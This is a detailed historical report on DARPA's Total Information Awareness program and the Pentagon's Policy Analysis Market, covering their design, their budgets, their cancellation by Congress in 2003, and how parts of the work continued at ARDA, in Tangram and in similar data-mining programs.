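# What became of Total Information Awareness and the Pentagon's policy market, and what their history implies for AI-enabled threat monitoring

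## What the cancelled programs were and how they ended

Total Information Awareness (TIA) and the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) were American research programs of the early 2000s meant to warn of attacks and political upheavals. Both belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, and from 2002 both were part of its Information Awareness Office (IAO). TIA would have searched records of everyday transactions for signs that terrorists were preparing an attack. PAM would have let members of the public trade contracts on political and military developments in the Middle East, so that officials could use the prices as forecasts. The Pentagon cancelled PAM on 29 July 2003, a day after two senators denounced it, and Congress ended TIA and closed the IAO about two months later.

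DARPA had set up the office in January 2002, in response to the September 11, 2001 attacks, to pull together existing software projects and start new ones. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. American RadioWorks' *John Poindexter* calls him "a leading figure in the Iran-Contra scandal", the secret sale of arms to Iran that helped finance rebels in Nicaragua. His past affected how Congress received his ideas. Ron Wyden, the Democratic senator from Oregon who became the program's chief opponent, told reporters that the choice of Poindexter "raised the bar" for the agency.

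### How TIA would have worked

In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, a speech to a DARPA conference in Anaheim, California, on 2 August 2002, Poindexter (2002) compared the search for terrorists with the hunt for submarines in an ocean of noise. People who plan an attack have to make transactions, he said, and "they will leave signatures in this information space". At a press briefing on 20 November, Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, listed records that included passports, visas, work permits, driver's licenses, credit cards, airline tickets, rental cars, and purchases of guns and chemicals (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002). Software would look for connections between these records and events such as arrests.

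The U.S. Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), issued the following May, gives the fullest account of the procedure. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine attacks on the United States, drawing on past cases, estimates of what terrorist groups could do, and guesses at how they would adapt to new defenses. For each attack, the team would work out the necessary preparations and the transactions these would involve, such as buying air tickets for a reconnaissance trip, paying for specialized training, or buying materials for a bomb. The transactions would form a template, which analysts would run against the databases their agency could legally search. Other software would then link the people found to further people, places and events. Analysts would write competing explanations of what they saw and send them to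 policy staff, who would work out possible responses and the risks of each. DARPA hoped for warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and for templates that covered at least 90 percent of known past attacks by foreign terrorists.

Most of the controversy concerned pattern-based search, which means searching everyone's records for a suspicious pattern. Subject-based search starts from a known suspect and follows that person's connections, as detectives did long before computers. The department's example of a missed lead of the subject-based kind was an al-Qaeda planning meeting in Malaysia before the 2001 attacks. The CIA did not get the participants onto immigration watch lists until August 2001, after they had entered the United States. Better subject-based tools might have helped there, but they would not help against a "sleeper" cell with no known tie to any suspect. The department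 gave this as its reason for developing templates of suspicious patterns. Because a template contains no name, software can test it only against the records of a whole population, nearly all of whom are innocent.

TIA in the narrow sense was "a program of programs," as the department put it, which integrated parts supplied by the office's other projects. Genisys aimed to let an analyst query many incompatible databases as though they were one. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery was meant to pull people, places and relationships out of text such as intelligence reports and join them into networks, usually starting from something already under suspicion. Human ID at a Distance worked on recognizing people by face, iris and gait at up to 500 feet. Genoa II, the successor to a project Poindexter had worked on for six years, was software meant to help analysts from different agencies build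 arguments together and record how they reached their conclusions. Translation and speech-to-text projects were meant to turn foreign broadcasts and documents into searchable English. Bio-ALIRT looked for early signs of a biological attack in anonymized or aggregate data on school absences, calls to poison control centers and sales of over-the-counter medicine. The office also funded research on hiding people's identities from analysts until the analysts were authorized to see them.

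DARPA's own language raised the question of whether the programs amounted to one giant database. Poindexter had told the Anaheim audience that relevant information must go into "large-scale repositories" and that Genisys should treat the world's scattered databases as if they were one. By May 2003 the department insisted that the data would stay where it was and that nobody contemplated a "grand database" of American transactions. The two descriptions are technically similar, because a federated system leaves the files in place and still gives its user a single view of them. The department conceded the point that mattered to privacy advocates when it wrote that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" that TIA's tools could eliminate.

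Very little of the system existed in 2003. DARPA had a test network whose main node was at the Army's intelligence command in Virginia. Nine military and intelligence organizations took part, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Analysts used the network to try out collaboration and link-discovery tools on real intelligence, including data from detainees captured in Afghanistan. Pattern-based search was still at the simulation stage. Researchers were building an imaginary population of about 10 million people whose calls, travel and purchases produced billions of transactions. A red team planted traces of fictitious plots among them. DARPA had no results to report from these tests. The department wrote that if the software could not find plots even in simulated data there was "no reason to proceed", and it did not expect a full prototype before fiscal 2007.

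The department also assured Congress that the tests used only synthetic data or lawfully obtained foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. According to *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 Congressional Research Service paper, the Virginia site was working with data about Americans that intelligence agencies could already hold under existing rules. Both accounts can be true, since lawfully held intelligence files also contain information about Americans.

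### What it cost

Public estimates of TIA's budget differed by a factor of more than ten. Aldridge put it at $10 million for fiscal 2003, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, calculated $112 million for the same year and $240 million over three years. The Congressional Research Service attributed the gap to people counting different things.

| Millions of dollars, by fiscal year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 (requested) | Total |
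|---|---|---|---|---|
| The integrating TIA prototype | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Programs DARPA had linked to the prototype, including the prototype | 65.0 | 83.8 | 110.6 | 259.4 |
| All programs of the Information Awareness Office | 80.0 | 99.5 | 137.5 | 317.0 |

The $317 million includes money for 2001, before the office existed, because several of its projects were older than the office, and its 2003 portion is the amount requested. The U.S. Department of Defense later gave a slightly lower 2003 figure for the prototype, $9.2 million, with $53.8 million planned through 2005.

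Most of the $137.5 million was not for searching personal records. Machine translation and speech recognition received $35.5 million, while Genisys and Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, the two projects closest to what the critics feared, received $25 million together. The critics' total was still correct under the definition used by DARPA's director, who regarded everything the office managed as part of Total Information Awareness. Any claim that TIA survived or died is therefore ambiguous, because the name could mean a $10 million prototype or a portfolio nearly fourteen times as large.

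### The Policy Analysis Market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a government falls this year and sells for 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and such purchases push the price up until it reflects what the traders jointly believe. These markets appeal to intelligence agencies because they give people with scattered bits of knowledge a reason to reveal them.

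Robin Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* gives the most detailed account of how the Pentagon came to fund such a market. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design the market, so he is not a disinterested source. The idea predated both Poindexter's office and the September 11 attacks. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing program at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to pay for research on prediction markets. DARPA called for proposals in May 2001, and by December two small firms had grants. One of them, Net Exchange, brought in Hanson and a colleague, and later the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company that would judge after the fact how much instability each country had seen. The Economist Intelligence Unit charged so much that the team dropped plans to cover the whole world and settled on the Middle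 East. In 2002 DARPA moved the parent program, FutureMAP, into Poindexter's Information Awareness Office, though Hanson writes that he never met Poindexter.

*DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) lists the eight nations the market would have covered: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each nation, traders would have forecast each quarter's military activity, political instability, economic growth, American military activity and American financial involvement. Other contracts would have covered US economic output, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism, with a few miscellaneous items to be added. That made about a hundred basic markets.

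What the designers cared about most was combinations, such as how a withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and next door. An illustration from the PAM website, which Looney reproduces, shows how it would have worked. It pairs the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy with the survival of Iraq's regime after a month of war, and sets hypothetical prices on the four possible outcomes:

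- both happen: 30 cents
- the monarchy falls but the Iraqi regime does not survive: 5 cents
- the regime survives and so does the monarchy: 20 cents
- neither happens: 45 cents

The prices add up to a dollar because exactly one outcome must occur. The overall probability of an overthrow is 0.30 + 0.05, or 35 percent. The Iraqi regime survives with a probability of 0.30 + 0.20, or 50 percent. The chance of an overthrow is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60 percent, if the regime survives and 0.05 / 0.50, or 10 percent, if it does not. An official reading those prices would have learned that traders expected a long war to endanger the king, which a single forecast for Jordan would not have shown.

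The software would have subsidized trading, and the team capped individual bets because it had budgeted only $50,000 for the subsidy. The cap was a few tens of dollars according to Hanson, but $100 according to Looney's article.

PAM is wrongly remembered as a place to bet on individual terrorist attacks. The planned markets included no contract on a particular attack; the closest was one on total Western casualties. Looney, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, also notes that assassinations were not officially listed as a likely market. The reputation began with the website, where Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, had put a faint sample screen in the background. He included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as colorful examples of miscellaneous items.

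The Pentagon's May report made matters worse. In describing FutureMAP as a whole, it gave as a typical question whether terrorists would attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year, and explained that one contract would pay $1 "if an attack takes place". Anyone who read that passage next to the sample screen could reasonably conclude that PAM would sell such contracts. PAM's designers did plan to add contracts on specific events as situations arose, such as American recognition of Palestine, so only the operators' judgment would have kept out more objectionable ones.

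### From the Anaheim speech to the closure of the office

Privacy criticism followed Poindexter's August 2002 speech within weeks. In Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* (2002), the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg tied him to the administration's "penchant for secrecy", although Poindexter had said that his office would build a prototype and not operate it. The wider public heard of TIA on 14 November, when William Safire devoted a New York Times column to it, "You Are a Suspect". The column, which Citizens for Limited Taxation reposted, described a computerized dossier on every American that combined commercial records with everything the government held, and called it "the supersnoop's dream". Democracy Now! (2002), a broadcast news program, quoted the passage a week later. Safire warned that all this would happen within weeks if Poindexter got his way. He was plainly wrong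 about the timing, since the prototype was years off and the tests used invented people. But his list of records overlapped with the one Aldridge read out six days later.

Congress first attached conditions to TIA. Wyden's amendment to the omnibus spending law of February 2003 required the administration to deliver a detailed report on the program within ninety days or lose the funding, unless the president certified that ending the research would endanger national security. The amendment also barred the Pentagon from deploying any TIA component, or transferring it to another agency, without specific approval from Congress. The Congressional Research Service noted that the amendment made exceptions for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence on people who were not US persons. The Pentagon had tried to pre-empt the vote a week earlier by creating an internal oversight board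 and an outside advisory committee.

The department submitted the report on the deadline, 20 May, and in it renamed Total Information Awareness as Terrorism Information Awareness. It explained that the old name had "created in some minds the impression" of a system for compiling dossiers on citizens. The change gained the program little support. By July the Senate's defense spending bill for fiscal 2004 cut off all money for the program and the House bill did not, so the negotiators reconciling the two bills would decide its future.

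In this setting Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, discovered PAM. On 28 July Wyden and Dorgan (2003), in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, called it a federal betting parlor on atrocities. Dorgan thought it "unbelievably stupid" and asked how Americans would feel if another government ran a market on the assassination of their leaders. The same day Dorgan (2003), in *DARPA and the Futures Market*, told the Senate that the Pentagon's website offered bets on a bioterrorist attack on Israel, the example the department had used for FutureMAP in general. In a letter to Poindexter, quoted in Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003), the senators also worried that terrorists might bet on their own plans for profit, or against them to mislead American intelligence, since DARPA had promised not to see traders' identities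 or funds.

The objection that terrorists could profit from the market was weak. Bets of a few tens of dollars would not finance a terrorist group, and Looney points out that a plotter who wanted to cash in could already trade airline shares or oil futures. Deception is a more serious problem, because misleading a thinly traded market might cost little. The designers knew this and had begun laboratory experiments on manipulation. The moral objection does not depend on the size of the bets, and neither does the diplomatic one, since the government's own website used the fall of a friendly king as its example.

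Hanson complains that in the day before the cancellation nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were correct, or whether it could drop the offending parts. The senators admitted relying "on the Web site alone", but Wyden also said that he had written to ask for details about this and other programs and had received no reply. The website was out of date. Its schedule had registration opening on 1 August, live trading starting on 1 October, and 10,000 traders by January. According to Hanson, the team was unsure of its funding and by then planned to start on 1 September with a hundred testers, who would each receive $100, and to open to the public in January.

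The Pentagon gave in the next morning. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the market would end and that he had learned of it from the newspaper on his way to the hearing, The Washington Times (2003) reported. He said "I share your shock" but praised DARPA as "brilliantly imaginative", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*. DARPA's formal notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gave the technical reasons that adversaries might manipulate such a market and that people might stop trading once the authorities used it to prevent attacks. It also described FutureMAP's purpose as "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks", which did not correct the public's idea of PAM.

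The senators had used PAM as a way to reach TIA, their larger target. That same day, in *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, Wyden and Dorgan (2003) turned to TIA, which Wyden called a runaway horse and an umbrella for more than ten other programs.

Poindexter resigned next, but sources date his resignation differently. Hanson puts it on 30 July, and *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (2003), a 31 July statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, already treats it as a fact. However, Route Fifty's *In his resignation, Poindexter defends projects* (2003), published in August, reports that he sent a five-page resignation letter to DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, the day before, with 29 August as his last day. Most likely, his departure became known at the end of July and he put it in writing in August.

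In the letter Poindexter blamed the political climate and ignorance of his programs. "We never contemplated spying and saving data on Americans," he wrote. That is a fair description of the research, but a working system might have done so, since one of the hypotheses being tested was that the government would benefit from access to transaction records it did not already hold.

In September, the House and Senate settled their disagreement in the defense spending law for fiscal 2004. The law closed the Information Awareness Office and ended TIA by name, but it allowed parts of the work to continue elsewhere.

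## Where the work went, according to laws, budgets, press reports and leaks

Congress used one section of the defense spending law for fiscal 2004 to ban TIA and to let part of it continue. Section 8131, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred agencies from spending money from that law "or any other Act" on the Terrorism Information Awareness Program. It made an exception for "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", a program that Congress described only in a classified annex and funded through the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the common budget of the intelligence agencies.

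The exception mattered because the ban was otherwise wide. Congress defined TIA as the program under either of its names, "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, and every component that DARPA had developed for it. An agency that took over a DARPA tool and renamed it would have broken the law unless it paid for the tool through the secret program. *Total Information Lives Again* (Waterman, 2006) reported that Tim Sparapani, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had complained to the news agency UPI that the administration had "flat out ignored Congress". That is unfair, at least on the published evidence, because the House and Senate negotiators created the exception themselves, and Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii announced it. *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003), in the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News, quoted him on 25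 September as saying that the negotiators "have agreed to allow this effort to continue".

Congress also allowed agencies to deploy the resulting tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The limit did not apply to research or testing. It also protected fewer people than the intelligence agencies' usual rules, which cover "US persons", meaning permanent residents as well as citizens. On the wording of section 8131, an agency could use the tools on a green-card holder in Ohio if the activity was otherwise lawful. Sniffen (2004), in the Associated Press report *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, read the section the same way.

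Some of the office's projects never left DARPA. The negotiators named four areas that could continue there and declared that none was a component of TIA: Bio-ALIRT, the disease-surveillance project; Rapid Analytic Wargaming; Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment; and the work on translating speech and text, including projects named Babylon and Symphony. FutureMAP, the program that included the policy market, was not on the list. Translation and speech recognition had made up about a quarter of the office's budget request for 2003, so a good part of Poindexter's portfolio could continue in public.

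The public part of the law does not identify the surviving components, the agency that received them or the amount of money involved. Five years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* still described them only as "unspecified subcomponents". The evidence for anything more specific comes from journalism, and its quality varies from claim to claim.

### The projects that moved

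Poindexter confirmed the move on the record in *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004), an article in CSO, a magazine for corporate security managers. He paraphrased Congress's decision about the less controversial parts as "we're going to move them into the classified annex of the budget", and added that their destination and content were classified. He had left the government before the law passed, but few people were better placed to know. His account also supported his argument that Congress had pushed the research out of sight and stopped the part that would have protected privacy.

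That February, people with direct knowledge of the contracts had told Michael Sniffen of the Associated Press that the surviving projects included some of the 18 in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, the program that linked people, places and events into networks. Congressional officials would not tell him which programs had ended. Some of this software was general enough to use on unrelated data. David Jensen, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts, had developed his tools on a public archive of physics papers and the Internet Movie Database, where they predicted whether a film would earn more than $2 million on its opening weekend. Not every contractor found new funding. Doug Lenat, president of the Texas firm Cycorp, told Sniffen that the closure of Poindexter's office had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in the company's budget.

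Two years later, Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006) identified two specific transfers. Both went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a little-known office that paid companies and universities to do speculative computing research for all the intelligence agencies. CIA director George Tenet had founded it in 1998, when experts worried that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was falling behind private industry. ARDA was based in the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, and Sniffen reported that it had a staff of eight technologists.

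The transfer of the TIA prototype, the core that tied the other tools together, is the better documented of the two. Hicks & Associates, a Virginia consulting firm, had won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build it. After Congress cut off the money, Brian Sharkey, a Hicks executive who had conceived TIA with Poindexter, wrote to his subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the firm would now describe the work as "Basketball". A colleague reminded the staff by email that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion." Harris also found Basketball in a public Pentagon list of agreements for fiscal 2004, which showed it fully funded until at least September of that year. The Pentagon's description, a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system for early warning and decision-making", repeated the original TIA contract documents word for word. Harris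 relied on unnamed sources to identify the new sponsor, but the Pentagon list supports them, since it placed the testing at a research center that ARDA ran jointly with SAIC, the defense contractor that owned Hicks.

The evidence that Genoa II, the software for helping analysts from different agencies reason together, continued depends more on sources Harris could not name. Intelligence sources told him that ARDA had renamed it Topsail. In October 2005 SAIC won a $3.7 million contract under Topsail, and the government's announcement described its aims in almost the same words that officials had used for Genoa II. Newsweek had published the name Topsail two weeks before Harris did, citing two officials, in a passage reproduced by SourceWatch, a collaborative website. Those officials called Topsail the core of TIA, while Harris identified Basketball as the core.

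Harris concluded that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only", a phrase that also opened the summary in Government Executive's *Controversial counter-terror program lives on* (2006). His evidence supports a narrower conclusion. By the time he published, a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts had told him that Topsail was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds", and Harris could not find out whether work on Basketball continued. TIA in the narrow sense, the prototype for which DARPA had requested $10 million in 2003, therefore outlived the ban by at least a year, as did one large companion project and some of the link-discovery research. Nobody has shown that the rest of Poindexter's portfolio did.

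Later accounts, even authoritative ones, often repeat Harris's investigation for National Journal. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes the move almost word for word as Harris's opening paragraph does, and cites him. The security writer Bruce Schneier's *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (2006) quotes a Technology Review article that also drew on National Journal. The expert committee behind the Council's report also made its own judgment that the cancellation had driven "the development and deployment" of data mining at the Pentagon from public view. Harris's documents support only the claim about development, since they record contracts and testing but no operational use of Basketball or Topsail.

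Officials never gave a direct public answer. At a Senate hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The Democracy Now! transcript, *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, records that John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, said they did not know. Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and until recently the head of the NSA, asked to answer in closed session. Harris presumed that the private answer was yes. That is a sensible guess, but an official might also decline to discuss a classified budget in public if the answer were more complicated.

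### Programs that resembled TIA

The government had other data-mining projects after 2001, and critics treated several as continuations of TIA because they looked similar. The most similar was Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, which aimed to extract useful information from text, audio, images and databases of a petabyte or more. In September 2002 ARDA awarded $64 million for it to more than a dozen companies and universities over three and a half years. Sniffen found that at least six of its contractors had also worked for Poindexter. Steven Aftergood, who tracked secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, told him that the whole congressional action "looks like a shell game".

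Aftergood was right that similar work went on, but Novel Intelligence from Massive Data cannot be a product of the ban, because its contracts were signed a year earlier. Whether it copied TIA is less clear. In Harris's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (Government Executive, 2006), former officials called it a spin-off of work that Poindexter's team had begun almost a year before it. Sniffen described it as separate but similar. Tom Armour, who had managed Genoa II, told Harris that the two offices discussed their projects regularly, so either could easily have picked up ideas from the other well before Congress intervened.

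Tangram is the clearest case of a later program that built on TIA's research. In 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, took ARDA over from the NSA and renamed it the Disruptive Technology Office. That autumn Harris obtained a technical guide to Tangram for contractors and described it in Government Executive's *Agency explores new tool to connect intelligence dots* (2006). Tangram would combine many methods of detecting terrorists, choose the best one for each set of data, and run continuously. The guide listed several former TIA projects, under their new names, among the research Tangram would build on. Three contracts worth almost $12 million went to Booz Allen Hamilton and 21st Century Technologies, both principal contractors on TIA, and to SRI International, which had worked on the original Genoa. Robert Popp, Poindexter's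 former deputy, thought Tangram and TIA were "very similar in concept".

Officials acknowledged in the guide that their software failed when they didn't already know a member of a hidden group, because its scores depended on a person's links to people already under suspicion. If they knew one member, it was very good at finding the others. They also acknowledged that researchers "cannot readily distinguish the absolute scale of normal behaviors", whether of innocent people or of terrorists. A single query could take days or weeks, and Waterman reported that they wanted it to run hundreds or thousands of times faster. The part of TIA that had most alarmed its critics, the search for suspicious patterns among strangers, was therefore still an unsolved research problem three years after the ban. Popp told Harris that his team had never tried to define normal behavior. "We avoided it. It was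 too hard." They had looked instead for specific signs of planning, such as last-minute air tickets paid for in cash.

A week after the article appeared, ODNI (2006) sent National Journal a letter of correction. Its spokesman wrote that Tangram involved no access to records of private communications or financial transactions, that the office's civil liberties staff supervised the research, and that the budget was a fraction of the $49 million Harris had reported. Waterman also reported that figure, from the procurement document. The spokesman added that no testing had yet occurred, but Tim Edgar, the office's deputy civil liberties officer, had told Harris that Tangram "is being tested" with synthetic data and foreign intelligence. According to ODNI's *Data Mining Report* of March 2009, researchers conducted elementary experiments in fiscal 2008, the program ended, and the office planned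 no further work.

Three more programs came from departments outside the intelligence agencies: ADVISE, a Department of Homeland Security tool for finding links in large collections of data; CAPPS II, a system for screening air passengers, and its replacement, Secure Flight; and MATRIX, a database for state police forces. The Congressional Research Service traced the passenger-screening programs and MATRIX in detail.

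| Program and owner | Dates | What became of it | Link to TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (ARDA) | Contracts from September 2002, for three and a half years | Continued after the ban on TIA | Sniffen found at least six shared contractors |
| Tangram (ODNI) | Contracts in 2006; ended by early 2009 | Elementary experiments, no further research | Built on renamed TIA projects, according to the contractors' guide; two shared contractors |
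| ADVISE (Homeland Security) | 2003 to 2007 | The department abandoned it after tests on personal data without the required privacy reviews | Similar purpose; no known transfer |
| CAPPS II and Secure Flight (Transportation Security Administration) | CAPPS II canceled August 2004; Secure Flight expected in 2010 | Watch-list matching in place of risk scores | Similar purpose; descended from an airline system of the 1990s |
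| MATRIX (Florida and other states) | Origins in September 2001; pilot July 2003 to April 2005 | Federal money ran out; states negotiated separately to keep the search tool | Similar purpose; no known transfer |

CAPPS II would have sent each passenger's name, address, telephone number and date of birth to commercial data companies, which would have returned a numerical risk score. A "yellow" passenger would have faced extra screening, and a "red" one would have been kept off the plane and referred to the police. The Transportation Security Administration meant it to replace an older system that Northwest Airlines had first tested in 1996 and that most US carriers were using by 1998, but canceled it first. The idea of sorting travelers by computer was therefore older than TIA and had its own sponsors. Secure Flight, which replaced CAPPS II, dropped the commercial data and risk scores (pattern-based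 search, in the terms of the TIA debate) and kept only the comparison of names with government watch lists (subject-based search).

MATRIX followed a similar course. Within days of the September 11 attacks, the Florida company Seisint used age, gender, ethnicity, credit history and other data to list 120,000 people with a high "terrorism quotient", and gave the list to the FBI and other agencies. The company credited the list with several arrests within a week. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scoring was reportedly dropped from MATRIX, which let investigators search 3.9 billion public records. Critics doubted this because they had seen no official document confirming it. The pilot cost the federal government $12 million. As many as 16 states had joined or seriously considered joining, but only four remained at the end. Police used MATRIX mostly for ordinary crime. Fraud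 made up 22.6 percent of cases, and terrorism or national security 2.6 percent.

### The NSA's own program

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's bulk collection of Americans' communications records. Judging by the dates, that collection probably did not grow out of TIA, although the NSA had housed the office that inherited the TIA prototype.

One of the leaked documents was a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general. According to a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Hayden approved new interception on 14 September 2001. Analysts could target only pre-approved foreign telephone numbers with terrorist associations, on lines between the United States and countries where terrorists operated. The *NSA IG Report* and Harris's reporting both date the much wider presidential program to 4 October. That program was already running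 when Poindexter, who had presented his plan to DARPA's director on 15 October, took charge of the new office the following January.

The program also originated outside Poindexter's circle. According to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, a 2009 joint review by several agencies' inspectors general, the first authorization grew out of talks between Hayden and White House officials. Hayden consulted the NSA's technical experts and lawyers about gaps in its intelligence, but nobody at the agency besides him knew the White House was preparing the authorization. The NSA had also been trying since the late 1990s to sort huge volumes of intercepted calls and emails, with its own competing projects, ThinThread and Trailblazer.

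The agency's data was different, too. According to the Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*, which summarized the leaked draft, the program collected the contents of telephone calls and emails, and the logs ("metadata") of each. The lawyers who approved it relied on the president's inherent powers as commander in chief. TIA was a research project with no power to collect anything, and it focused mainly on purchases, travel and official records that other organizations already held.

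The NSA began installing terminals on TIA's test network in early 2003, when it badly needed software to make sense of what it was collecting. Two former officials told Harris that NSA researchers had tried TIA's tools on their own data, apparently without the knowledge of Poindexter's staff. One of them recalled that the tools crashed under the strain. If these accounts are accurate, the NSA tried to use TIA's tools for its surveillance and was disappointed. Popp said that the agency had not used the tools in domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but that he could not speak for what it did separately. Harris, who had better access to these people than anyone else who published, told Democracy Now! that the question "remains uncertain". The public record does not rule out that the tools worked after 2003.

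A former official close to both efforts went further and told Harris that the agency's work looked enough like TIA to suggest that Poindexter had inspired Hayden. The dates show that he could not have inspired the program's origin, but he may have inspired some of the later analysis. The official suspected that Hayden publicly kept his distance from TIA because the controversy might lead people to ask what the NSA was doing.

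The White House had already told a few members of Congress something about this working program, which collected real people's communications. The Offices of Inspector General date the first briefings for members and their staffs to 25 October 2001, almost two years before the vote on section 8131. Congress as a whole was debating a prototype that had been running pattern searches on data about invented people.

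The legal history of the NSA's collection was separate from TIA's. On 19 March 2004, six months after Congress banned TIA, President Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped a week later. According to the leaked draft quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013), a post on a national security blog, the Justice Department and the NSA immediately began recreating the authority, this time as a court order. Neither step involved section 8131. Congress's limits on TIA's successors applied to money for particular tools, and the NSA's collection relied on neither that money nor that permission.

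### Palantir

A second supposed descendant is Palantir, the data-analysis company that Peter Thiel and Alex Karp founded after the September 11 attacks and that went on to sell software to intelligence agencies. Reports that they consulted Poindexter are plausible but thinly sourced. LittleSis' *John M Poindexter and Alex Karp are/were acquaintances*, an entry in a user-edited database of powerful people, states that Karp and Thiel reconnected in 2002 and decided to seek him out. A companion entry, LittleSis' *John M Poindexter and Peter Thiel are/were acquaintances*, dates the contact to 2003 and states that the former Pentagon adviser Richard Perle was the go-between and that Poindexter introduced Thiel to the problem of joining the government's scattered records. Poindexter was still running TIA in the first half of 2003, but the entries do not establish whether any meeting took place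 then.

None of these accounts describes Poindexter giving Palantir code or money. Fortune traces Palantir's software to an algorithm that PayPal, Thiel's earlier company, used against fraud, which Thiel and Karp thought could also find terrorists. The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) reports that the CIA invested early through its venture capital arm, In-Q-Tel, and cites Politico's estimate that Palantir won at least $1.2 billion in federal contracts between 2009 and 2016. Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley*, a critical commentary, presents Poindexter as taking advantage of the intelligence agencies' turn to private firms after he lost TIA. It describes that turn as already under way and estimates that for-profit business made up about 70 percent of the intelligence budget by 2007. Palantir would have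 had customers with or without his advice. At most, Poindexter gave its founders an account of the problem and perhaps some encouragement, and they had already learned a good deal about the problem from fraud detection.

### What moved

Of the five things that could have moved, Congress itself confirmed only the money, and the sum remains secret. The documented amounts are small compared with the $317 million spent on or requested for the office's programs over three years. Basketball inherited work under a $19 million contract, though DARPA had presumably spent some of that before the ban. Topsail's one published contract was worth $3.7 million. Tangram's contracts provided new money for new work. The classified annex may have held much more, but Lenat's deficit and Topsail's cancellation suggest that the new sponsor did not replace all of DARPA's funding.

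The test network moved along with the software, making the transfer more literal than most accounts convey. By August 2003 the network had 23 connection points and 320 users. ARDA took it over late that year, renamed it the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration, and kept Poindexter's schedule of experiments, which he had named after winds. According to official documents that Harris saw, the NSA had at least 15 connection points by December 2004. Lewis Shepherd of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Harris that the network let analysts run repeated searches across many streams of data that their tools had not been able to reach before. His account is the best public evidence that any part of TIA became useful to working analysts. ARDA dropped the research on privacy protection and the plan for permanent records of each user's activity. The public record of the network ends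 after 2006.

Most of the people who moved were contractors. Sharkey's firm went on building the prototype under a new name, SAIC won the Topsail contract, and two of TIA's principal contractors later worked on Tangram. Most of the officials did not move with the work. Poindexter became a private consultant, and although Harris reported that he kept his intelligence contacts, nothing on the record shows him directing the work. The field was small, and at least six of the contractors had been working for both Poindexter and ARDA in 2002, so some of this continuity would have existed without any transfer.

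Ideas are the hardest to trace, because the September 11 attacks gave many people the same idea at once. Seisint, the airline security officials and the NSA all wanted to find terrorists in large collections of data, and none of them needed Poindexter to suggest it. Tangram is the exception, since its designers listed the TIA projects they meant to build on. Even in Tangram, pattern-based search did not get past experiments, and intelligence analysts instead found the older method of starting from a known suspect useful.

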